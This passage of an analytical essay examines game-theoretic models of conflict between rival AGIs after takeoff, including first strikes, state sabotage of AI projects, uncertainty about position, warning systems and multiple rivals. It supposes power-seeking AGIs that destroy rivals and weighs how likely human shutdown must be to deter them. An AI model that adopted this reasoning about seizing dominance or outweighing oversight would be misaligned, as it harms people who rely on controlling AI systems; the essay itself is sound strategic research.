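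Bressler and colleagues find that peace is stable if defence has the advantage and war is unattractive. The LAD model has no such stable peace, even when both AGIs could prepare a defence in time. In Bressler and colleagues' model, a state already has its arms and defends itself automatically when attacked. An AGI in the LAD model has to give up something else to prepare a defence, so it is tempted to go without one. AGIs that already had strong defences when they completed takeoff would be more like the states.

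Bressler and colleagues then let the states choose how much to spend on arms, and repeat the game for as long as peace lasts. They find that the states' welfare falls and then rises as offence gains an advantage. Welfare is highest when defence is much easier, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. As offence gets easier, deterrence requires more arms and welfare falls. Eventually the states can't afford enough arms to keep the peace, and they go to war.

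Once offence has the advantage, strengthening it further improves welfare again, because striking first then matters more than having more arms. An attacker that starts with the same arms as its rival and doubles them raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent if m is 1, but only from 90 to about 95 per cent if m is 9. States therefore spend less on arms, and Bressler and colleagues also expect wars to be shorter and less destructive.

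Welfare in the model is the combined payoff of the two states, including the one that is destroyed, and it leaves out bystanders, so this result doesn't mean that AGIs with powerful attacks would be good for people. A quick war between AGIs might do less damage to people caught in the middle, but it would also leave one AGI without a rival. The result also fails if even the winner would lose more from a war than it gained, in which case neither state attacks.

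The LAD model doesn't have the same U-shape, because victory is worth the same however long the war takes. It also treats defence as permanent, so peace doesn't require continual spending. If AGIs had to keep improving their defences for years, the leader would have another reason to attack, since destroying its rival would end the expense. Bressler and colleagues see a similar pressure in Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1 per cent of national output in 1933 to 20 per cent in 1938. Hitler already wanted wars of conquest, but the cost of rearming made peace harder to sustain.

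AGIs might also misjudge which situation they are in. Bressler and colleagues warn that governments have often overestimated how well an attack would work. In 1914, Germany and France both believed that offence had the advantage, and they attacked each other at about the same time. A leader that wrongly believes no defence would be ready in time has as much reason to strike as if it were right.

### States that sabotage a project before takeoff ends

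The models so far assume that only AGIs attack, and only after takeoff. But a government that fears a rival's AGI can attack before it has one of its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival complete dominance, or that might escape its developers' control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such sabotage already deters states. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

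In one proposed series of increasingly severe actions, a state would begin with spying, then secretly interfere with training, for example by corrupting data or a model's parameters. It could next attack a data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Protecting a project from all this would be difficult. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, and burying it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff.

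Sabotage makes takeoff time (TT) important again, because a state must detect the project and sabotage it before takeoff ends. Suppose a state detects the project 40 days after takeoff begins and needs 30 days to act. It can carry out the sabotage by day 70, which is soon enough if takeoff lasts 100 days but too late if it lasts 50. A change in TT that affects the leader and the laggard equally doesn't help either gain on the other, but a longer takeoff gives outsiders more time to intervene.

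Delaney makes a similar point in a review of the MAIM argument, using the example of an American project that the Chinese government fears. China may not notice the danger in time if progress is too fast, while the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is too slow. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably leave China enough time to respond.

Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI projects can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify sabotage. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly which aircraft a NATO country would shoot down, but it is still more careful than it would be if nobody responded. A state could also make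 its limits clear by starting with minor sabotage.

The threat also requires good intelligence on the rival's project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for an international moratorium, which states would enforce with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Such a plan assumes that others can monitor AI progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judges that both monitoring and interruption are probably feasible while training the best models takes thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this may change. It adds that projects would need enough security to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but not so much that rival states couldn't observe and sabotage the projects.

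A state that sees the danger may still decide against sabotage. Delaney notes that China might fear a war with the United States, or expect to catch up by copying American models. The United States might also refuse to give in and continue its project at protected sites. Delaney gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect to be disempowered, 60 per cent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would then back down. The combined probability is about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that sabotage is likely enough to affect a forecast but too uncertain to rely on.

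Sabotage also wouldn't necessarily lead to a multipolar outcome. If the leader is seven weeks ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, the second project takes the lead by more than four months. That project may then win instead, unless rivals can sabotage it too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind a standoff in which every project is vulnerable, so nobody can race ahead.

The leader's own government could use the same methods to lengthen the lag. In the earlier example with a 40-day attack, a 20-day defence and a 15-day lag, the laggard survives with 5 days to spare. Sabotage that delays the laggard's project by more than 5 days would let the leader win. Burdette and Demelash ask, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals.

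In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the strategy against its critics and say it needs stabilising measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several, including agreed escalation steps, inspections, and data centres far from cities. Others would rather not depend on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The research organisation RAND describes a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons without slowing AI progress. In the LAD model, resilience would work like a defence head start, and wouldn't require anyone to judge when a rival's project had become dangerous.

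### Conflict between AGIs and people

States that sabotage a project are trying to stop an AGI before it can act. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against using their model with people as the second player after an AGI takes off. People have no takeoff of their own, and there is no obvious way to define how far they lag behind an AGI.

Their other reason is that the model relies on an analogy with computer security, in which one attack can completely destroy an AGI and one defence can stop all later attacks. They think disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war, so they recommend existing economic models of conflict instead.

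The problem with defining a lag is perhaps less serious, because one could compare the date when an AGI could attack with the date when people would have a defence ready. The difference in the kind of conflict is harder to address, because people live all over the world under many governments, and it is hard to imagine one defence that would protect everyone permanently.

People could still affect whether one AGI attacks another. Suppose the leader is sure to defeat the laggard, but the attack reveals what the leader is doing, and people then shut it down with probability h. If shutdown is as bad as destruction, attacking is worth 1 − h. If peace is worth 0.6 to the leader, it would hold back when h is above 0.4, even though the laggard cannot deter it.

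Human oversight is less of a deterrent to a leader that fears attack. If no defence would be ready in time and the laggard has a 50 per cent chance of attacking, holding back is worth only 0.3 to the leader. People would then need a 70 per cent chance of shutting the leader down if it attacked to make it hold back. This assumes that they wouldn't shut down a peaceful AGI. If they might, the leader has even less reason to hold back.

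### More options than attack and defence

A commenter on the draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader even more, because the leader could use its information and resources in ways that don't fit into a single attack or defence. For example, it could buy computing power, gain influence over people or hinder the laggard's project before takeoff.

One such option is to defend first and attack afterwards. The leader then completes its attack at DT + AT, counting from the end of its takeoff, and the laggard's defence is ready at LT + DT. The defence times cancel, so the attack succeeds if AT is less than LT. With an attack time of 40 days, a defence time of 20 and a lag of 50, the leader is protected on day 20 and completes its attack on day 60, ten days before the laggard's defence is ready. A leader worried about a faster laggard can therefore protect itself without giving up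 its chance of winning. The laggard can't do the same against a leader that defends, because the leader's defence is in place before the laggard completes its own.

But more options don't always help the leader. The laggard could hide, persuade a government to protect it or copy the leader's methods. The leader has a head start equal to the lag in anything an AGI can begin only after takeoff. Human supporters can act before either takeoff, and the laggard's supporters may start at the same time as the leader's or earlier.

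## If an AI does not know its position or can see its rival's choice

In the models so far, each AGI knows whether it began takeoff first, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Both assumptions are doubtful. A company can use an AGI internally for months before outsiders learn of it, so a new AGI may not be able to tell whether a rival is ahead. And an attack that takes weeks to prepare may leave traces that a rival can see.

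### A lag that can be negative

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent uncertainty about position with a signed lag. For two AGIs, α and β, LTαβ is the time from the start of α's takeoff to the start of β's, so it is positive if α leads and negative if α trails. From β's point of view, the lag has the same size but the opposite sign.

In their example, α is certain that six months separate the two takeoffs but only 50 per cent confident that it is ahead. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to a lag of six months and 0.5 to a lag of minus six months.

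α's attack beats a defending β if

AT < LTαβ + DT

With a lag of six months, this is the leader's timing rule, AT < DT + 6. With a lag of minus six months, it becomes the laggard's rule, AT + 6 < DT. Suppose an attack takes eight months and a defence takes four. Then α's attack succeeds if α leads, because 8 is less than 4 + 6, but fails if α trails, because 8 + 6 is not less than 4. A trailing α also needs β not to attack, since β would strike first.

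The size of the lag can be uncertain too. Suppose an AGI estimates that it is 30 days ahead, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 30 days. It is then about 84 per cent sure that it leads. But if an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes 20, it must be more than 20 days ahead to beat a rival that defends, and the probability of that is only about 63 per cent.

### Whether uncertainty discourages attack

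Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons to expect an AGI to attack less if it is unsure of its position. An AGI that might be behind is less confident that its attack would succeed, because being behind would delay everything it does by the length of the lag. It also has more reason to fear an attack, which makes a defence more valuable. They therefore propose making AGIs less sure of their positions.

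Both reasons can be checked with the earlier payoffs (1 for victory, 0.6 for peace, 0.5 for a failed attack or a successful defence, and 0 for destruction) and the three timing cases from the previous section, all with a 30-day lag. The table gives the expected utility of each choice for an AGI with a 50 per cent chance of leading.

| Attack and defence times | Rival's choice | Attack | Defend | Pursue other goals |
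|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 days | Attack | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Defend | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Other goals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 40 and 20 days | Attack | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | Defend | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Other goals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 60 and 20 days | Attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | Defend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Other goals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If an attack takes 10 or 40 days, each AGI does best by attacking, whatever its rival does. Both attack, and the one that is ahead wins, as it would have if it had known its position.

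Fear of attack is a weak reason to defend here because a defence would often be useless. If an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 50, neither the leader nor the follower can finish a defence in time. If an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes 20, only the leader can defend itself in time, so an AGI that fears it is behind gains nothing from defending if it is right.

Uncertainty also makes the laggard more willing to attack. With a 40-day attack, an AGI that knew it was behind would not attack a leader that defends, because the attack would fail and peace is worth more. If it instead has a 50 per cent chance of leading, attacking is worth 0.75 and it attacks. It attacks a defending rival whenever it thinks its chance of being ahead is above 20 per cent.

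Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own example leads to the same result. An AGI with the beliefs they describe puts its chance of beating a defending rival at 0.92 or more if it leads, and at no more than 0.02 if it trails. If it doesn't know whether it leads or trails, its chance is at least 0.46. That is far lower than if it knew it led, so their first reason is correct. But attacking a defending rival is still worth at least 0.73, well above the value of peace.

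Attacking is the best reply to every move unless an attack takes 60 days, which is long enough for a defence to be in time from either position. In that case, pursuing other goals is better than attacking if the rival defends. Attacking is still never worse than defending, and it is better than defending if the rival pursues other goals. If both AGIs always attack, neither can do better by changing its choice, and a unipolar outcome is certain, whereas its probability was only 0.09 when the AGIs knew their positions.

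That is the worst of many equilibria. In the best equilibrium where both AGIs use the same strategy, each attacks with probability 1/6 and otherwise defends, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.03. This equilibrium is fragile, because any small chance that the rival will neither attack nor defend makes attacking better than defending.

The result depends on a failed attack being worth exactly as much as a successful defence. If defending lowers an AGI's payoff by only 0.02 instead of 0.1, a successful defence is worth 0.58, and defending is the better reply to an attack. In the equilibrium where both AGIs behave alike, each then defends with probability 0.81 and attacks with probability 0.03. The probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.012, which is low because defending reduces the payoff so little. It is the same if both AGIs know their positions, so uncertainty about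 position does not reduce it further.

### When AGIs that prefer peace fear each other

Those AGIs all value victory above peace. Uncertainty might matter more to AGIs that would rather live in peace but are afraid of being attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem during the Cold War. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted, because each feared that the other would attack out of fear.

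In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

Schelling's first model shows that such fears need not build up. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. Each player also has a known probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, through error or irrationality. If the rival's P is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a rational player holds back. If the rival's P is 0.6, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks.

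If both players are below the threshold of P = 0.5, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so the danger stays at its original level. If either player is above it, both attack.

The model assumes that players who both prefer peace will trust each other to choose it. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) drops this assumption. In its model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack, and each has a slightly different private estimate of how much peace is worth, so neither can be quite sure what the other will do. This uncertainty changes the condition for peace even if the estimates are almost perfect.

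If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as it is worth more than attacking a peaceful rival. With private estimates and equally strong groups, the condition is stricter:

peace − attacking a peaceful rival > attacking an attacker − being attacked while peaceful

The left side is what a group would lose by starting a war, and the right side is what it would gain by striking first at a rival that is about to attack.

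Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition can be applied, by analogy, to two peaceful AGIs when no defence is ever in time. Suppose each values peace at 0.6, victory at 0.5 and defeat at 0. If neither knows who leads and both attack, each has an even chance of striking first, so attacking is worth 0.25. Attacking a peaceful rival would lower an AGI's payoff by 0.1, but attacking an attacker instead of waiting would raise it by 0.25. Under the condition, the two end up at war although both prefer peace.

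Now suppose that both AIs know who leads. If the leader attacks, it will destroy the laggard first, so the laggard gains nothing by attacking too and has no reason to attack out of fear. If the leader understands this, it doesn't have to worry about such an attack, and peace survives. Chassang and Padro i Miquel similarly find that unequal weapons can make peace between groups easier to keep, provided that the weaker side has enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. The weaker side gains little by striking first, and the stronger side therefore has little to fear.

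Increasing uncertainty about position could start the war it is supposed to prevent. It does make an AGI less willing to attack in one case, where the rival has a fixed probability of attacking by mistake. A leader that knows its position strikes when that probability is above 1/6, because striking makes it safe. An AGI with only an even chance of leading holds back until the probability reaches 2/7, because its attack might come too late to protect it. Uncertainty therefore helps if each AGI trusts the other's judgement and mainly fears an accident, but it hurts if each mainly fears that the other will attack out of fear.

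This fear makes both sides more aggressive only in some conflicts. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when the losses from fighting are small and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression becomes less aggressive itself. AGIs that could destroy each other quickly and with little loss to themselves seem to fit the first, more dangerous case.

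Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that a promise to stop a war can help keep the peace even if the war would be stopped late, because the promise makes being attacked less terrible. The equivalent for AGIs might be a promise to restore a destroyed system from a backup. Suppose that this raised the value of defeat from 0 to 0.35 and left the value of victory at 0.5. The gain from attacking an attacker would fall from 0.25 to 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 lost by attacking a peaceful rival. Peace would then survive even if the AGIs did not know which of them was ahead.

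### Hiding information about rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose giving AGIs less information about each other. They admit this may surprise readers who know the usual view in political science that better information helps prevent wars. They answer that information helps mainly by letting the parties strike a deal, and their model excludes deals.

But information can prevent an attack even without a deal. As in the earlier example with vaguer estimates, a leader may attack only because it doesn't know that it would almost certainly fail.

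It may also be hard to keep an AGI ignorant of its rivals. By definition, it has a reasonably accurate picture of the world and wants power, so it would have strong reason to investigate them. Developers can hide release dates and test results, but an AGI might still learn a lot from chip purchases, electricity use or a rival's published research.

Developers who hide their progress from AGIs would probably also hide it from one another, and that could change how carefully they work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that race to build a dangerous technology. Each state starts with some research capability and chooses how much to invest in safety. Each unit of safety reduces its performance by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, and is more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states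 if it has neglected safety.

A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number m, which measures how decisive a small lead is:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

With a lead of 1, the leading state wins about 73 per cent of the time if m is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 5. If m is zero, each state is equally likely to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart in capability compete less and can be safer, but states that are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so making capabilities public usually makes a disaster less likely.

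Secrecy did this kind of harm in the race for the atomic bomb. The United States put speed before safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

These results answer a different question from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. In the race model, states that are still developing the technology risk causing an accident through haste. The model has no attacks, and its players aren't AGIs that have completed takeoff, so the results can't show whether an informed AGI is more likely to attack. They do suggest that secrecy between developers could cause accidents even if it made AGIs more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy is safer in very decisive races, but the LAD model's winner-takes-all rule doesn't necessarily make the race decisive in their sense. Their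 decisiveness parameter, m, measures whether a small lead in research wins the race to build the technology. That may depend on luck even if the winner can then disable everyone else.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are fairly confident that more uncertainty about rivals and positions would make multipolar outcomes more likely without making people less safe. That confidence seems too high. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures are especially likely in conflicts between AIs and people, so secrecy that also hid information from people could add to that danger.

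### Attacks and defences that a rival can see

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also sketch what would change without private deliberation, if both AGIs knew that the laggard would learn of any planned attack before deciding whether to defend. The leader could no longer surprise the laggard, so it would have to consider how likely the laggard is to defend if the leader attacks, rather than how likely the laggard is to defend in general.

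The table covers the case with a 60-day attack, a 20-day defence and a 30-day lag, where again only the leader can attack and only the laggard can defend. Its first row repeats the mixed equilibrium found earlier.

| What an AGI can see | Leader | Laggard | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | Attacks with probability 1/6 | Defends with probability 0.8 | 0.03 |
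| The laggard sees an attack in time | Never attacks | Doesn't need to defend | 0 |
| The leader sees whether the laggard defends | Never attacks | Always defends | 0 |

If the laggard sees an attack in time, it will defend, because survival is worth 0.5 and destruction is worth 0. The leader therefore expects 0.5 from attacking and 0.6 from peace, so it doesn't attack. Both get 0.6, which is the best result they can share.

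If the leader can instead see whether the laggard defends, the laggard always defends, because the leader would otherwise attack. The leader then prefers peace, so the outcome is again multipolar, but the laggard gets only 0.5 because it spent resources on a defence that the leader never tests. Showing the defence could also backfire if it reveals flaws before the defence is complete. If the leader learned enough to cut its attack time from 60 days to 45, it would strike on day 45, five days before the defence was ready.

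Free roles complicate this a little, because a laggard that can also attack will do so if it sees that the leader is neither attacking nor defending. A leader that can't see this coming has to defend itself, and both still survive. If each can see the other's preparations in time, neither has to defend. The laggard's attack would arrive on day 90, so the leader could wait until day 70 to begin its 20-day defence.

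### Warnings that come too late

If day 0 is the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack arrives on day AT. A defence takes DT days, so the laggard has to start it before day AT − DT. With a 60-day attack and a 20-day defence, that is day 40. The laggard completes takeoff on day 30, so it has ten days to notice the attack. If it notices on day 45, its defence is ready on day 65, five days after the attack arrives.

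With a 40-day attack, the laggard would have to start its defence before day 20, but it doesn't complete takeoff until day 30. It may therefore discover the attack at once and still be unable to stop it. In general, a warning can help the laggard only if the lag is shorter than AT − DT, which is also the condition for a defence to work without a warning. Observation can save the laggard from guessing whether it needs a defence, but it can't help a laggard that is too far behind to defend itself.

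The same limit applies when the leader can see the laggard's defence. If an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes 20, the laggard's defence could be ready on day 50, so the leader must start its attack before day 10. At that point the laggard is still 20 days from completing takeoff and has no defence for the leader to see.

The laggard's human engineers could act earlier. If they saw the 40-day attack on day 5 and could build the same defence in 20 days, they would finish on day 25, before the attack arrived and before their AGI completed takeoff. They could also build defences in advance and let others inspect them. Information is therefore most useful to a laggard that is far behind if it reaches people before takeoff ends.

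Warnings can also be unreliable. Suppose again that a defence would be in time from day 30, and that the laggard detects an attack with probability r and never has a false alarm. If the laggard defends only after a warning, an attack is worth 1 − 0.5r to the leader, which is less than peace is worth only if r is above 0.8. A less reliable system doesn't deter the leader by itself, so the laggard must sometimes defend without a warning.

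A mediocre warning system is worse than none because it raises the probability of a unipolar outcome, from 0.03 when r is 0 to about 0.06 when r is 0.5 and 0.08 when r is 0.7. The laggard relies on the system and defends less often when it gets no warning, so the leader can attack more often. Once r exceeds 0.8, the probability of a unipolar outcome drops to zero.

False alarms add to the danger if a side responds to a warning by attacking. Schelling notes that a more sensitive warning system misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. If each side responds to greater danger by making its system more sensitive, each becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other a reason to do the same. Here the fears do multiply, even between rational players. If the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they may be better off with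 no warning systems.

An AGI that responds to a false alarm by defending itself wastes some resources but doesn't start a war. Warning systems are therefore much safer if an AGI can defend itself in time after a warning. If it can't, its only useful response may be to strike first, so any false alarm could start a war.

Schelling suggests that a side may benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, or from paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a leader that prefers peace might let others monitor its computers, so that a frightened rival could see that no attack was under way. Such monitoring is hard to combine with the proposal to keep AGIs ignorant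 of each other, because a laggard that can't see what the leader is doing can't tell whether an attack is coming.

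## If there are more than two AIs

Several companies are racing to build advanced AI, so the first AGI may have many rivals instead of one. In an appendix, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their model to any number of AGIs and conclude that a unipolar outcome generally becomes less likely as the number of AGIs grows. Whether they are right depends mostly on how much the rivals differ from one another.

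### The condition for beating every rival

In the extended model, each AGI chooses between attacking all the others, defending itself and pursuing its other goals. Each rival i has its own lag behind the leader (LTi) and its own defence time (DTi), and the leader needs a time ATi to attack it. If all the rivals defend themselves, the leader's attack produces a unipolar outcome only if

ATi < LTi + DTi for every rival i

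An AGI further back has a harder task, because it also needs every AGI ahead of it not to attack. A completed defence stops attacks from all sources, so no AGI needs a separate defence against each rival.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that an attack fails if even one rival survives, and that the leader values all such failures equally, however many rivals survive. They admit that disabling a few key opponents might be worth a lot to the leader.

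They expect a larger number of AGIs to favour defence because an attacker has to divide its resources among more targets and meet one more timing condition for each extra defender. Each AGI also faces more potential attackers, which makes a defence more valuable. A failed attack might also bring sanctions from more parties.

### When extra conditions add nothing

Suppose an attack takes 40 days, a defence takes 20, and three rivals trail the leader by 30, 50 and 70 days. Their defences are ready 50, 70 and 90 days after the leader's takeoff ends. If the leader can attack all three on day 40, it strikes 10 days before the nearest rival's defence is ready, and earlier still relative to the others. Adding more rivals further back would make no difference.

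If all rivals share the same attack and defence times, only the one closest behind the leader matters. Extra rivals can still help by narrowing that rival's gap to the leader, as in the earlier calculation with more projects. Otherwise, they matter only if they differ from one another or divide the attacker's effort.

When the outcomes are uncertain, each extra rival can lower the leader's chance of beating them all. Suppose the leader has a 0.9 chance of beating each of nine rivals. If the outcomes are independent, it beats all nine with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If a single unknown, such as how long an attack takes, decides every contest, the leader beats all nine or none, and the probability stays at 0.9.

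The truth is probably somewhere in between. If the leader's margins are normally distributed and half the variance in each comes from something that all the contests share, any two margins have a correlation of 0.5, and the leader beats all nine rivals with probability 0.61. Nine rivals then protect one another about as well as five independent ones would.

Even a 0.39 chance of victory may be enough for the leader to attack. With the earlier payoffs (1 for victory, 0.6 for peace, 0.5 for a failed attack or a successful defence, and 0 for destruction), the leader attacks if its chance of victory is above 0.2. It would take 16 independent rivals to bring the chance below that. Sanctions could deter the leader with fewer rivals. If sanctions by nine rivals reduced the value of a failed attack to 0.25, the threshold would rise to 0.47, above the leader's 0.39 chance, and it would hold back.

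### Dividing the attacker's effort

Extra rivals slow an attack less if the leader can reuse more of its work. The table uses the three rivals from the example above and assumes that the leader attacks them in order, starting with the nearest, and that attacking the first takes 40 days in total.

| Work that applies to every rival | Extra work for each rival | Attacks finish on days | Rivals that survive |
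|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | None | 40, 40, 40 | None |
| 30 days | 10 days | 40, 50, 60 | None |
| 5 days | 35 days | 40, 75, 110 | Those 50 and 70 days behind |
| None | 40 days | 40, 80, 120 | Those 50 and 70 days behind |

When the leader divides its effort, the nearest rival no longer determines the outcome. The leader defeats that rival in every row of the table, but more distant rivals survive because the leader is too busy to reach them in time.

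But the leader may also grow stronger with each victory. Suppose the leader in the last row takes over each defeated rival's computers and works faster in proportion. The second attack then takes 20 days and the third about 13, so they finish on days 60 and 73, and the leader defeats all three rivals. Millidge describes a similar effect, in which a small head start compounds because larger AGIs have more resources to grow with. He thinks AGIs might avoid much of the internal friction that slows large human organisations.

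### More potential attackers

Having more potential attackers does give an AGI more reason to defend itself, if it can do so in time. With the same payoffs, defending is better than pursuing other goals when the chance of being attacked is above 1/6. If each rival attacks with probability 0.1, defending is justified against two rivals but not against one, because the chance that at least one of the two attacks is 0.19.

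If no defence would be ready in time, the same danger is a reason to strike first. The peaceful leader in an earlier example valued victory at only 0.4, but attacked if its chance of being attacked was above 1/3. It would not attack if it faced a single rival with a 0.1 chance of attacking. It would attack if it faced four independent rivals, each with the same chance, because the chance that at least one of them attacks is about 0.34.

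Having more laggards can also make each one less likely to defend itself. Suppose again that an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 20, and only the leader can attack. If every laggard is less than 40 days behind, each can defend itself in time, and the leader wins only if none of them does. In equilibrium, the probability that nobody defends must be 0.2 however many laggards there are, because the leader is indifferent between attacking and peace only at that probability. The leader still attacks with probability 1/6, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is 0.03, the same as with one laggard.

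The laggards themselves are worse off when there are more of them. A single laggard defends with probability 0.8, but if there are nine and they all behave alike, each defends with probability 0.16, because each relies on the others to discourage an attack. The chance that a given laggard is destroyed rises from 0.03 to 0.14. If the leader also valued partial victories, the laggards would have to defend more often to discourage it.

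### Making AGIs different from one another

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose making AGIs more heterogeneous, so that they are vulnerable in different ways. An attacker could then reuse less of its work, which corresponds to moving down the table.

The proposal works best when rivals are close together. In the table, the extra work for each rival must take more than 25 days to save any of them. If the rivals instead trail the leader by 30, 32 and 34 days, anything over 7 days of extra work saves the last one. In both cases, variety saves the rival the leader attacks first only if it also slows that attack.

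Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that variety could make alignment harder, because a method that works on one AGI might not work on another. Suppose five developers could pool their research on a single method with a 50 per cent chance of success. If they worked on five different designs instead, each might have only a 15 per cent chance. The probability that at least one AGI is aligned would rise slightly, from 50 to 56 per cent, but the probability that all five are aligned would fall from 50 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. Variety then helps only if one or two aligned AGIs can protect people from the rest.

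### Whether similar systems share weaknesses

Separately built systems can fail in the same ways, though engineers have long hoped they would not. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write the same missile-defence program without talking to one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 such inputs. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

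Variety still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and found a smaller gain. Groups of five programs achieved only 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all five.

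Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend continues, the most capable rivals may have the most similar weaknesses.

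One way to express this is as an effective number of independent systems:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different companies' models may not help much, because *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the same formula, those three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a group's diversity.

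None of these tests measured whether one attack could disable several systems. Two models can misjudge the same election without having the same security flaw, and some shared errors may reflect hard questions. Shared software is a more direct danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of AI insurance, gives the example of a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software. It also mentions attacks that could corrupt the training data of every developer. One attack could still disable nine AGIs with different designs if they all relied on the same vulnerable component.

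### Coalitions and bystanders

The extended model does not include coalitions, but rivals that cannot defend themselves alone might manage it together. Suppose an attack takes 40 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and three rivals trail the leader by 30, 32 and 34 days. Working alone, they would be ready on days 50, 52 and 54, so an attack on all three on day 40 would destroy them. If their systems are similar enough to use the same repairs, and they divide the work perfectly, they finish by day 39 and all survive.

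This kind of cooperation would be less useful if the three had completely different flaws, because their combined effort could save only one of them and the other two would have little reason to help. Similarity therefore helps rivals defend themselves jointly, although it also makes them easier to attack.

Millidge expects coalitions to prevent a unipolar outcome unless growth is extremely fast. He compares AGIs to players of empire-building games, who join forces against a leader who could beat any one of them alone. He notes that these alliances form more easily in games than they did between historical states, partly because players can communicate instantly. AGIs could presumably communicate instantly too, but a coalition also needs its members to keep their agreements.

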